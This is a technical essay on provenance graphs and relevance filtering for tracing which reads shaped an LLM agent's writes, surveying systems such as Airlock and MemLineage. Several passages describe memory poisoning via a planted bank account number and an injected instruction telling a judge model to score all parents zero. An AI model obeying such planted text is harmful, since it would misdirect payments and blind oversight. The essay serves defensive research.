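# Which Reads Shaped a Write? Relevance Filtering and Attribution in Language-Model Pipelines

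## Reads, writes and what it means for one to derive from the other

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop. On each turn, the surrounding software, called the harness, assembles the model's context from instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories, tool results and messages from other agents. The model produces text, and the harness acts on it by sending a message, saving a file, running a tool or storing a memory. Anything in the context before the model acts is a read, and any output that persists or has an effect is a write. Writes later become reads, sometimes weeks afterwards and for a different agent.

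An operator who learns that a stored record was wrong can fix it quickly, but still has to find the emails, files and memories that came out wrong because of it. The usual approach is to build a provenance graph, with directed edges from reads to the writes attributed to them, and follow the edges forward from the bad record. The writes this search reaches are the record's blast radius. The hard part is deciding which edges belong in the graph, since the search itself is trivial.

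Suppose an agent handles orders for a bakery wholesaler. A customer, Adler, emails to ask for 40 sacks of flour by Friday. The harness gives the model four reads: Adler's email, a price list, a memory note that the mill Corvin delivers in 3 days, and another agent's message about yeast stocks. The model makes three writes: an order to Corvin, an email promising Adler the flour by Friday, and an invoice. The next day someone finds out that Corvin takes 13 days. The promise is wrong because of the note, but the invoice is fine because it needed only the email and the price list. The log records the reads and writes but not which reads shaped which writes. Each read is a candidate parent of each write, so there are twelve possible edges, of which perhaps six are real.

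Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in agents, distinguish delivery from dependence. Their relation USE holds whenever the harness supplied an item to a step, and it "asserts no influence". DEPEND-ON holds if the step would have gone differently had the item been absent or different. A harness can log USE directly, but someone has to infer DEPEND-ON, for instance by removing the item and replaying the step. Wang and colleagues rank edges reported by the agent itself as the weakest kind, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

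A read-relevance gate (not an established term) is a rule that drops a candidate edge when the read seems irrelevant to the write. Some gates compare texts. Others compute an attribution score, a number for how much the read influenced the write, and drop edges that score below a threshold. Judging whether a gate works requires a definition of what it is meant to detect.

### Influence as a counterfactual

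A read influences a write if the write would probably have been different without the read, all else held fixed. "Without the read" can mean that the read is deleted or that it is replaced. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists deleting an event, replacing it and neutralising it as ways to test what the event caused. For a faulty read, deletion and replacement can give opposite answers about whether it influenced the write.

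Suppose Adler had wanted the flour within 20 days. With the faulty note in context, the agent answers yes. Without the note, the agent has no delivery time, so it writes to the mill to ask, and the reply to Adler changes. With the note corrected to 13 days, the agent answers yes again. The reply depended on the note but not on the error in it, so nobody needs to repair the reply. Deleting the note can also fail to reveal that a reply depended on the error. If the model would have assumed 3 days anyway, because that is normal in the trade, the agent still makes the Friday promise without the note, and only correcting the note prevents it.

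So deleting a read tests whether the write depended on it, while correcting the read tests whether its error harmed the write. The definition above uses deletion, which is more practical because an operator often knows that a record is bad before knowing what it should contain, and a planted instruction has no correct version. But an operator deciding what to repair would usually prefer the result of the correction test, and a method that does well on one test can do badly on the other.

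A read can influence a write with or without passing on its content. The Friday promise carries the note's content, lightly transformed, but the order to Corvin may not. If the agent picked Corvin over a mill down the road because of the 3-day note, the order depends on the note, even though it contains no delivery time, only a quantity and an address. Wang and colleagues reserve the relation DERIVE for content that is a transformation of other content, and they describe a case in which a tool output changes an agent's decision although the final answer neither derives from the output nor is supported by it. A search for copied text would find the promise but miss the order. It can also overcount, because a write may repeat a phrase from a read whose removal would have changed nothing. This happens when the context holds independent support, meaning other sound evidence that would have led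 to the same write.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) measures how often a search agent's reads matter even though they don't look useful. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. It first retrieved a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention her party. A reader given only that passage and the question could not answer it. But the agent needed the passage to learn whose party to look up, and it put her name into its next query, which found the party.

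They ran the agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions that each need several facts. They then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 observations. About 36% of the documents helped the run but were useless to a reader who saw them alone, and the rank correlation between usefulness to the run and usefulness to that reader was −0.026, effectively zero. When they used ordinary retrieval scores instead of the isolated reader, the 36% fell to 27%. The median document had exactly zero measured effect, so at least half of the documents gave the run no help on balance. Some of those may still have influenced the run by making it worse.

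Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored changes in answer quality, the quality of the next search and the number of turns, so a deletion that changed a query's text but not its score counted as no effect. The Lingle passage is easier to account for with a provenance graph than with a relevance score. The query containing the copied name is a tool call, and therefore a write. Matching texts step by step would reveal the edge from the passage to the query, but comparing the passage with the final answer would not.

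### Chance

The same model with the same context can produce different writes, because it samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models still vary when the sampling temperature is set to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token, because the order of floating-point operations depends on how the provider batches requests. A single-stream local model with a fixed seed did replay exactly. In all other cases, removing a read yields a distribution of outcomes, so the read's influence has to be defined as a change in that distribution.

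Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model makes the same write again with the read in context, and $p_0$ the probability that it does so without the read. We want to measure $p_1 - p_0$. Suppose the agent picks Corvin in 60% of runs with the note and 30% of runs without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. A single re-run without the note is not enough to show that the note mattered, because the agent picks the other mill in 70% of such runs but also in 40% of runs with the note.

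*ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing diagnoses of agent failures, makes this comparison. It replaces a suspect step with a corrected action, lets the agent continue five times, and subtracts the success rate of five "paired placebo" continuations that start from the original action. The subtraction removes the effect of restarting and the agent's chance of recovering by itself. But with only five runs per side and true success rates of 60% and 30%, the standard error of the difference is 30 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) also treats the result of one pair of replays as a noisy measurement that equals the effect on average, and it couples the random draws in the two branches to reduce the noise.

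Coupling the draws also follows "all else held fixed" more literally. One can describe sampling a token as adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and picking the candidate with the largest sum, which is known as the Gumbel-max trick. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses those random numbers when regenerating text after a change, so that only the input differs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers suitable random numbers for text that already exists. In the flour example, if the choice of mill comes down to a single token with two candidates, then exactly half of the runs that picked Corvin with the note would have switched without it under the same random numbers ((0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6), which is right on the boundary of "probably" in the definition. This notion is cleaner for questions about one particular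 write that already happened, but it requires the model's token probabilities. Many hosted services restrict access to these, so most people use fresh re-runs instead.

All of these comparisons need a rule for when two writes count as the same. If the wording must be identical, almost every re-run differs and every read seems influential. If the rule is too loose, "delivers in 3 days" and "delivers in 13 days" count as the same write because both are about delivery times. Tool calls can be compared by their arguments. For memories and emails, someone has to decide which facts matter, and experiments that use different criteria will report different amounts of influence for the same agent.

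### Precision and recall of a blast radius

Let $B$ be the set of writes that a method reports as the blast radius of a faulty read, and $T$ the true dependents, the writes that the read in fact influenced. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose a harness delivered a bad record to 8 writes and the record influenced 3 of them. A method that counts every delivery as a dependency flags all 8, for a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1. A gate that keeps 4 of the 8, including 2 of the influenced writes, has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3. The gate reduces the number of sound writes flagged from 5 to 2, but it misses one bad write, which stays in the system unreviewed.

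Whether that is a good trade depends on what the writes do. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the two errors in security terms: a missing event can sever a connection and hide a real information flow, and an errant one can implicate a harmless process. If the missed write is a payment, one miss probably does more harm than re-checking five sound notes. But if the response is to delete everything in the blast radius, false alarms destroy good work.

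The gate's numbers are also less impressive than they look, because a gate that kept four of the eight writes at random would catch at least two of the three true dependents half the time. Counting every delivery gives a precision equal to the share of deliveries that mattered. This is the natural baseline for any gate, and it varies a lot between systems. A precision of 0.5 is a small improvement on the worked case's baseline of 0.375, but it would be a large gain for an agent that retrieves fifty memories to use one, where the baseline is 0.02.

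The recall of 1 also needs qualifying, because it covers only influence from content delivered to the agent. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) found that memory records an agent never reads can still misdirect it by changing which other records retrieval returns.

### Chains

So far every write has been one step from the faulty read. In a running system, the Friday promise becomes a calendar entry, another agent reads the entry and books a van, and a third writes a summary of the week's bookings. To trace the summary back to the faulty read, a method has to find every edge between them. If it finds each true edge with probability 0.9, independently, and no other path exists, it finds all of a five-edge chain with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Averaged over the five writes in the chain, recall is about 0.74. A method that scores 90% on single edges can therefore miss about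 a quarter of the affected writes in a chain of this length. It is most likely to miss those at the far end, which the operator is also least likely to notice by hand.

The independence assumption can fail in either direction. A separate five-edge path to the same write raises the chance of reaching it from 0.59 to 0.83. Clustered misses also raise this chance. A text matcher that fails on paraphrase will miss every edge of a chain in which each agent rewords the last one, but find every edge of a chain in which agents copy. If misses cluster perfectly, 90% of chains survive whole and the other 10% lose every edge.

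False edges have the opposite effect. Suppose the harness later delivers each write to eight new writes, and none of them truly depends on the faulty record. Counting every delivery implicates 8 writes in the first generation, 64 in the second and 512 in the third. A gate that wrongly keeps one edge in four implicates 2, then 4, then 8. The number of falsely implicated writes shrinks from one generation to the next only if the gate wrongly keeps fewer than one edge in eight. Deliveries overlap more than this in real memory stores, so growth stops earlier, typically when the blast radius covers most of the store.

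Even a graph with no false edges can overstate the damage. Suppose a faulty note changes one sentence in a customer summary, and a later agent takes only the phone number from that summary. The note influenced the summary and the summary influenced the phone call, but the call does not depend on the note. Wang and colleagues accordingly mark DEPEND-ON as not transitive in general. Following edges forward treats it as transitive, so the method loses some precision over longer paths.

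### The same problem in operating systems

Security researchers faced this difficulty long before language models. To investigate an intrusion, they build a provenance graph from the operating system's audit log, with processes, files and network connections as nodes. They trace backward to find the point of entry and forward to find the consequences. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines forward tracking as finding every node that causally depends on a starting point, which is the same as finding its blast radius. The paper warns that causal dependence in such a graph means only that one event could have influenced another, since the log does not record what happened to the data inside a process.

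The standard assumption, as Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017) state it, is that a write depends on every earlier read in the same process. This is harmless for a program that runs for a second. But when a browser has been open all day, every file it saves seems to depend on everything it loaded before then. Researchers call this dependency explosion (or dependence explosion).

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an example in which a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a trojan. Tracing back from the trojan through the audit log led to the Firefox browser, and from there to 225 connections, any of which could have been the source. The whole graph had 354 edges. A cruder filter, which cut each process's history into segments between network reads, reduced it to 145 edges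 but removed some that were needed to trace the trojan back to the phishing email.

All 94 long-running applications they examined handled events in a loop, with one iteration for each request or message. Their own remedy, BEEP, therefore treats each iteration as a separate unit and also records the memory accesses that link units. This reduced the graph to 23 edges and kept the true path. In *Taming the Costs of Trustworthy Provenance through Policy Reduction*, Bates, Tian and colleagues found that the log can also omit an object without loss if the system's access policy forbids any flow from that object to the application under study. That reduced storage by 36% to 89%.

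Language-model agents have no boundary as convenient as a loop iteration. Within one call, any token the model produces can depend on anything in the context, and no policy prevents the third document from influencing the second sentence. The nearest equivalent to BEEP's units would be a fresh context for each task, but this works only to the extent that the tasks are separate. Within a context, the boundary has to come from a judgement about relevance, which can be wrong in the same way as the filter that lost the email.

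False edges in these systems also spread, as in the branching example. *HOLMES* (2018), a detector for long-running attacks, describes a compromised web server that writes to its error log. If someone logs in separately and displays the log, the display program counts as a descendant of the attack. Unless the analysis prunes such links promptly, everything that program touches also counts as a descendant. The resulting graphs can be far too large for people to take in. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey of technical managers who put the ideal graph at around 10 to 100 edges, while raw graphs can exceed a million.

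### What can serve as ground truth

Precision and recall presuppose that someone knows the true dependents. There are three common ways to get them.

An experimenter can plant a false value that occurs nowhere else, such as a delivery time of 17 days, and search for it downstream. Wherever it appears, there is little doubt about its source. This is an easy and exact way to trace copied content, but it misses the value's influence on choices that don't repeat it, unless the experimenter designs the task so that a visible decision depends on the value. A distinctive planted value is also probably easier to trace than an ordinary mistake. Shah plants the causal structure itself, in small synthetic models. In one, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and the method gave those steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the analytic total of 0.91. This is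 a sensible check on an attribution method's arithmetic, but it cannot show how often an actual agent's reads matter.

Human annotators can instead read the context and the write and mark what the write used. They can recognize paraphrases and work from logs of real use. But they compare contents, and content alone can't establish whether the write depended on a read. An annotator will tend to credit a document that states the answer even if the model already knew it, and may pass over the Lingle passage because it doesn't state the answer. Annotators also disagree about how much support is enough, so Wang and colleagues want the threshold fixed in advance and the agreement between annotators reported. Judge models, which are separate models that read the transcript and identify the responsible items, work from the same evidence. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best accuracy at identifying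 the step that caused a failure was about 14%. Newer judge models may well do better, but they are still limited to the evidence in the transcript.

Re-running the agent without the read comes closest to the definition, but the original and altered runs drift apart. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen from the list of available actions, then let the agent carry on. One step later, the two runs made the same choice in only 28% of pairs, and the similarity between the pages they had reached, measured by shared words, had fallen to 0.52. After that, the altered run has no counterpart to, say, the original's seventh write, so there is no clear answer to whether that write would have been different without the read.

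One approach is to re-run each write separately from its logged context, with only the faulty read removed. This tests direct edges well but misses the indirect route, because a summary written earlier from the faulty read stays in the context with its error. Re-running the pipeline from the point of removal includes the indirect route but also redraws every later random choice. Shah notes that an irrelevant early step can then appear to matter, only because redrawing it also redraws the decisive later step. Duplicates cause a different failure. If the wrong delivery time is in two notes, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so deleting them one at a time makes it seem that neither influenced the write.

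Re-running is harder when tools act on the world, because a replay could send a payment a second time. Shah used mocked tools. A re-run also establishes dependence only for the model that did the writing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define a document's effect relative to one agent at one step and do not claim that it carries over, so the true dependents found by replaying a Qwen model may differ from those for a Llama or Claude model reading the same documents.

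## Airlock: counting every delivered input as used

The simplest way to build a provenance graph is to add an edge for every delivered input, without checking relevance. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that act on the physical world. Airlock is a guardrail for EdgeCitadel, a runtime that runs agents on several machines and passes messages between them. When an alert names an agent's output as faulty, Airlock follows the graph forward from that output and blocks the effects that haven't happened yet, such as a command on its way to a lamp. Airlock has to be quick, and containment took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main experiments, which probably leaves no time to replay a step or ask another model which inputs the step used.

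An invocation is one run of an agent on one task. Unless an invocation declares which of its inputs it used, the runtime counts them all as used. An agent can therefore shorten its own list of parents by declaring its inputs, but Wang and colleagues have the least trust in edges based on an agent's own account.

### How taint spreads

EdgeCitadel records three kinds of edge. Data edges run from a message, file or other artifact to the invocation that received it. Session edges link an agent's successive invocations in one conversation, because a later turn can draw on whatever an earlier turn left in memory. Authority edges form a tree linking each agent to the agents it delegated work to, and permissions can only narrow as they pass down the tree.

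Data often reaches agents over which the sender has no authority. In one of the test workflows, an agent in one team produces a wrong value, a teammate passes it to a second team, and an agent there commands a device based on it. Stopping the first team after that hand-off leaves the command in place.

A unit becomes tainted if it consumes a predecessor that is already tainted. If the bakery agent sends an invoice at 10:00 and first reads the bad note about Corvin at 10:05, the invoice stays untainted. Without this time condition, one bad read would taint everything the agent had written.

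The rule still errs towards marking too much. Airlock checks the sender's taint when a message arrives, so a clean message can be marked as tainted if its sender becomes tainted after sending it, even though the message's content can't have changed. When logs from different machines arrive out of order and the controller can't tell which event came first, it can assume taint.

### A bad schedule in a smart home

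One test case is a smart-home service in which three agents must carry out 81 tasks and answer 45 user requests. Scripted workers stand in for language models, so every run follows the same plan. The fault is a corrupted entry in the device schedule. Once the assistant reads the entry into its shared memory, session edges carry the taint to every later turn.

When the alert comes late, 15 seconds after the fault, 15 of the 81 tasks are tainted. Seven tainted lamp commands have already gone out, and Airlock can still prevent 13 more. Blocking the source no longer helps, because the assistant has its own copy of the schedule and issues the lamp commands itself. Stopping the source's whole team leaves users without any answers. Full quarantine, Airlock's default, pauses every tainted invocation and withdraws its permission to act on the outside world. That stops the lamp commands but also stops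 the assistant from answering, while automation that never read the schedule keeps running. The optimized cut withdraws only the assistant's permission to command lamps. It stops the same commands, and the assistant still answers at least 96% of requests.

Those answers don't count as correct, though, because Zhan and colleagues count only uncontaminated replies. Under the optimized cut, the assistant gave an average of 32.6 tainted replies per run, but the number of correct answers at the late alert is zero under every control they tried, in all 55 runs.

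When the alert is raised as soon as the fault occurs, the answers are all correct if the hold takes effect before the assistant first reads the schedule, and otherwise none are. Blocking the source took effect in time in all 5 runs. Full quarantine and the optimized cut each did so in 1 of 5 runs, so each averaged 9 correct answers out of 45.

Zhan and colleagues also tested these controls on workflows of seven agents, with 54 faulted runs per control. They call a run clean if no tainted command or publication reaches its destination after the alert. Work kept is the share of healthy tasks at risk that finish without being redone, weighted by the computation each one needs. The last column covers ten more runs in which every tainted agent also issued undeclared commands and started new tasks.

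| Control | Clean runs (of 54) | Healthy work kept (median) | Heavy spread: clean runs (of 10) and work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the source's output | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% | 10, with 54% kept |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% | 10, with 54% kept |
| Optimized cut | 54 | 100% | 10, with 100% kept |

Blocking the source and stopping its team usually failed because agents elsewhere had already read the bad output. The optimized cut's lead over full quarantine is less consistent than the medians suggest. Over 48 matched runs, it kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, it kept 0.76 points less. Its advantage was clear in the ten runs with the heaviest spread.

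### What the rule costs

None of these figures measures how many recorded edges were real. Zhan and colleagues score healthy work from the plan and from ledgers at the destinations, not from the provenance graph. A false edge can therefore affect the score if it makes Airlock stop a task that the plan counts as healthy. This happened under the optimized cut, where they list session edges that tainted healthy invocations as one of three causes for 51 of the 57 healthy tasks lost. A missing edge would have shown up as a faulty command that got through, and none did in the 54 runs.

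But the plan fixes which inputs a scripted worker uses, whereas a language model may ignore most of what it receives. In the paper's experiments, the authors never re-ran a model without one of its reads or asked annotators what it used. They did match all 1,870 state changes in the physical lamps to logged commands, which is a good test of whether commands can bypass the log but doesn't test the edges between reads and writes.

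A second smart-home experiment, this one with language models, comes closest to a measurement. Agents prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and an assistant answers six questions about the day. The experimenters corrupted one booking as the top-level planner read it. Full quarantine left all six questions unanswered. Under the optimized cut, the assistant answered five correctly with every model, and only the question about the corrupted room was affected. If a reply counts as truly dependent only when the bad booking made it wrong, the taint rule has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6 on these replies.

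That figure is rough, because it would be 1/2 if three of the six questions had been about the corrupted room, and because a correct answer can still have depended on the bad read in the deletion sense. Even so, the zero in the first smart home is probably too pessimistic a guide to what a language model would do, since one bad entry in memory needn't spoil every answer.

In the paper's case study, two commercial coding agents reviewed a document, a third revised it, and all three coordinated through a shared board. A lagging copy of the document store served old text to a reviewer three times, and from the three resulting writes, the rule tainted 11 of the board's 22 entries. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their graph tracks exposure to data rather than its influence. Repairs also spread the taint, because an agent has to read a tainted text to fix it, and reading it taints the fix.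 The controller recomputed its response 23 times while the agents were repairing the document. The edge from the error to the fix is arguably correct, since nobody would have written the fix without the error, but an operator would not want to block the fix. Zhan and colleagues propose letting a person endorse a repaired artifact, which would clear its taint.

Counting all deliveries also gives every edge the same weight, which makes it harder for an operator to trace an error backward. In 36 runs the alert identified only a downstream symptom, so Airlock had to estimate where the error began. All the upstream candidates had the same evidence score, so Airlock ranked them by distance. Each time, the symptom ranked first and the true origin second. Airlock then started containment from the top-ranked candidate. In the workflow where the error began in the top-level plan, containment missed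 the other branches that the plan had fed, and none of the nine runs ended clean.

### Choosing which actions to stop

The optimized cut takes the tainted set as given. Let $X$ be the tainted invocations and $t$ a node that stands for all protected effects, such as lamp commands. Let $G$ be the graph of pending messages, results and commands. Each action $a$ available to the controller, for instance pausing a task, revoking a permission or holding a single command, removes a set of edges $R(a)$ at a cost $c(a)$. From the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all such actions, the controller picks the cheapest subset $C$ that cuts every route from $X$ to $t$:

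$$\min_{C \subseteq \mathcal{A}} \sum_{a \in C} c(a) \quad \text{such that } G \setminus \bigcup_{a \in C} R(a) \text{ has no path from } X \text{ to } t.$$

This problem is hard in general, but a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the exact answer here in about 0.03 milliseconds because the actions nest. For example, pausing a task blocks everything that revoking its permission would block.

In the smart home, the optimal solution is to remove the assistant's access to the lamps. The solver leaves replies alone because a reply isn't a protected effect, so no forbidden path runs through it. It doesn't determine whether a reply about the weather is related to the schedule. The set $X$ is unchanged, so for a given trace, full quarantine and the optimized cut start from the same blast radius, with the same precision and recall. They differ only in how they respond to it.

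The outcome then depends on the weights in the cost function. In simulations of the smart home with an early alert, Zhan and colleagues gave tainted replies no value. The solver blocked the assistant's read of the schedule, and users got clean answers to every request in all 120 runs. When tainted replies counted as useful work, the simulation produced 13,556 wrong replies. These weights treat all tainted replies alike, whereas a good relevance gate could separate the spoiled replies from the sound ones.

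Airlock blocks external effects but doesn't roll back an agent's memory, so someone also has to clean up afterwards. Once the lamps are safe, the smart home's operator still has to check about 33 tainted replies and can't use the graph to decide which to check first.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Counting every input as used gives full recall on delivered content, but only if the log is complete and arrives in time. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents on two machines, log entries reached the controller up to about two minutes late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean.

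This caution is worthwhile only if a miss does enough harm. Suppose that checking a flagged write takes effort $c$, that missing an affected write does harm $M$, measured in the same units, and that a given write has probability $p$ of being affected. Dropping the write from the blast radius saves $c$ but adds an expected harm of $pM$, so a gate should drop it only if $p < c/M$. With one reply in six affected and no way to tell which, dropping replies is worthwhile only if $M$ is less than $6c$. If the write unlocks a door and $M$ is $1000c$, dropping it requires reliable evidence that the chance of influence is below 0.1%. Probably no current relevance score is reliable enough for that.

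Security researchers make the same choice in information-flow control, which attaches labels to data (such as "untrusted" or "payroll staff only") and restricts where labelled data may go. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a model's output by default takes the combined restrictions of everything in its input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this as sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that there is no better option for now, because how labels should pass through a language model remains an open problem. It also identifies a drawback called label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

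Narrowing the labels by matching text would be risky. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a note covered by a confidentiality agreement, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", which becomes "Improved login security" after two rounds of rewording. A keyword tracker may find nothing to label, although the sentence still describes the confidential work.

A broad taint set can also serve as input to a narrower check. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a taint tracker collects the records that could have reached an outgoing message, and a separate model call compares them with the message. Because the checker has the records, it can catch paraphrases and coded references that a filter reading only the message would probably miss.

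Deleting personal data is a clear case where missing an influence does harm. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes DeLLM, a chat memory that handles requests to forget. If a user has mentioned living in Paris, deleting only the messages that say so isn't enough, because the assistant's later suggestions may reveal the city. DeLLM therefore deletes the original message, every reply that had it in context, every reply that had one of those replies in context, and so on. Ohrimenko accepts that this rule is strict and that some applications could relax it.

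In an ordinary chat, where each reply has the previous exchange in its context, the rule would require deleting every message after the forgotten one. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, the ones most similar to the user's question. This is also a relevance filter, but it acts before the read. If it leaves out a useful message, the answer gets worse, but the graph doesn't lose an edge, because the model can't use text it never received. Compared with delivering the whole history, filtering lowered gpt-4.1-nano's accuracy from 84% to 79% on one set of conversations. On a longer set, accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to deal with.

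Ohrimenko then tested deletion on invented personas. Deleting with DeLLM reduced accuracy on questions about the forgotten fact from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% of a model with no memory, and accuracy on the facts to be kept stayed at 100%. Deleting by text similarity, at a threshold low enough to forget as thoroughly, reduced accuracy on the kept facts to 25.8%. The comparison favours DeLLM, however, because the facts to be kept were all in the user's messages. DeLLM's graph has edges only into the assistant's replies, so following them never deletes a user message. Accuracy on the kept facts could therefore have stayed at 100% even if DeLLM had deleted every assistant reply.

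## MemLineage: scoring each read and keeping those above a threshold

For an agent's long-term memory, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) scores each candidate parent and drops the edges with low scores, whereas Airlock counts every delivered input.

MemLineage defends against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that enters an agent's memory and later leads to a harmful action. Suppose the bakery agent reads a web page where someone has posted a false bank account number for Corvin, and saves a summary in its own words. The agent wrote the summary itself, so the note passes a signature check, and it looks like any other note about a supplier. When the agent pays Corvin three weeks later, only the edge from the web page to the note shows that the account number came from a stranger.

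MemLineage stores a list of candidate parents with each new memory entry and gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1. The entry also has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and levels 2 and 3 count as untrusted. The writer signs the whole record so that an attacker can't later edit it undetected. When the agent attempts a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the trust levels of the memories that influenced it and can block the action if any of them is untrusted.

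The formal definition counts everything in the context at the time of writing as a candidate parent. Unless the calling program specifies the parents itself, however, the software uses only the results of the most recent retrieval as candidates for the next write. If the agent retrieves the web page, then retrieves the price list, and then writes its note, the page may still be in the context but would not be a candidate, so no scoring rule could identify it as a parent.

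### Three ways to score a parent

The simplest rule, Coarse, gives a weight of 1 to every parent in the retrieval results or tool output. This is Airlock's rule applied to memory. It uses only the log and takes almost no computation. Ouyang and Hou describe it as an upper bound on recall and a lower bound on precision, though a scorer that keeps the wrong parents can have lower precision.

The second rule, LMSelfEval, uses a judge model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each parent semantically influenced the new entry. It needs only text, so it works with closed models, but it adds a model call to every write. The rest of MemLineage's processing took a median of 0.21 milliseconds per write. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, timed a different judge, which screens memories for malicious content, at about 2 seconds per call.

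A judge should remove many of Coarse's false edges, since it can give a low score to a page on an unrelated subject. It is likely to miss reads that influenced a choice without leaving any content in the entry. It is also open to attack, because an attacker may have written the text it scores and included an instruction to score everything at zero. Ouyang and Hou put each candidate inside a JSON string, tell the judge to treat these strings as data, and cap the input at 20 candidates of 2,000 characters each. The caps stop an attacker from overloading the judge, but an instruction 3,000 characters into a page could influence the writer model and never reach the judge.

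If the call to the judge times out, the software assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as the safe response, but it is safe only if the threshold is lower than that weight. A threshold of 0 keeps every edge with a positive weight, whereas with a threshold of 0.30, a time-out could drop the edge to the attacker's page.

The third rule, AttnAttr, uses attention. When a transformer generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, which determines how much information the head takes from each of them. AttnAttr adds up the attention from the new entry $c$ to the parent $p$ over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

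$$w(p,c) = \sum_{\ell,h} \text{attn}_{\ell,h}(c,p).$$

This requires access to the model's internals, so it works only with open-weights models that the operator runs and instruments. Ouyang and Hou call it the strongest of their three rules, but they left measuring it to future work.

As written, the formula doesn't give a number between 0 and 1. In a model with 28 layers of 28 heads, a parent that receives 1% of each head's attention scores 7.84, and an average share of 0.13% is enough to score above 1. Almost every parent would pass any threshold below 1, so the rule is nearly equivalent to Coarse. Averaging the attention would keep scores between 0 and 1. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains agents to manage long contexts, averages attention over the heads of the final layer and the tokens of the answer, so its score can't exceed 1.

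But averaging makes the reads share a fixed total. If an entry draws equally on twenty memories, none can score above 0.05, and a threshold of 0.10 drops all twenty. So a threshold that works for short contexts may fail for long ones, even if attention tracks influence perfectly.

Attention doesn't track influence perfectly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that averaging it across layers and heads can be quite inaccurate. The paper's method instead deletes random subsets of tokens from training examples, measures how the deletions affect the model's output, and uses these effects to learn how much weight to give each head. Scoring a new output then requires no deletions. The results were comparable to those of methods that perform deletions for every example, which needed several times as much computation.

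*MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a method for tracing answers to passages in long documents, gives a reason for the inaccuracy. An attention head can concentrate on the passage that contains the answer while other heads retrieve the answer, so a high attention score may come from a head that played no causal part. It is better to choose heads by how they respond to changed evidence, but this has to be done for each model.

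### How an untrusted label spreads

Once it has the weights, MemLineage computes the new entry's trust level with one rule:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p).$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of candidate parents, $\tau$ is the threshold, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Higher levels are riskier, so the entry takes the riskiest label among the parents above the threshold.

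Suppose the note about Corvin has two parents, the web page (level 3, weight 0.6) and the trusted price list (level 0, weight 0.9). With a threshold of 0.3, both pass and the note gets level 3, even though the price list has the higher weight. With a threshold of 0.7, only the price list passes and the note gets level 0. The threshold is a read-relevance gate, and the entries left at level 2 or 3 are in effect the combined blast radius of all the untrusted sources. Since each entry stores its weights, an operator could redo the trace with a lower threshold after an incident, without calling the judge again.

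Ouyang and Hou prove a property of this rule that they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. If every edge on a path from an untrusted entry to a later one has a weight above the threshold, the later entry is untrusted too. This is because a parent at level 2 or above on such a path contributes at least 2 to the maximum, so its child is also at level 2 or above, and the same argument applies to each later edge. The result holds however many trusted parents join along the way, however often the agent rewords the text, and however many months pass between sessions.

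The theorem is about weights, though, not influence, so it would hold even for a scorer that picked its weights at random. It protects against an attacker only if the scorer gives a high enough weight to every edge through which the attacker's text influenced the next entry. Ouyang and Hou write $r_K$ for the scorer's recall over chains of $K$ steps and say they have not proved a lower bound on it. One missed edge breaks a path, and the chance of a miss grows with the length of the chain. The guarantee also covers false edges, so a label that an entry wrongly picks up from an irrelevant page persists down every strong path from that entry.

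The weights cover only edges into memory entries. To determine which memories influenced a tool call, the gate checks the memories that the call's parameters mention. If "mention" means shared text, the gate will connect a payment to the note that supplied the account number, but like any text match, it could easily miss a note that only affected the choice of mill.

### Threshold and chain length

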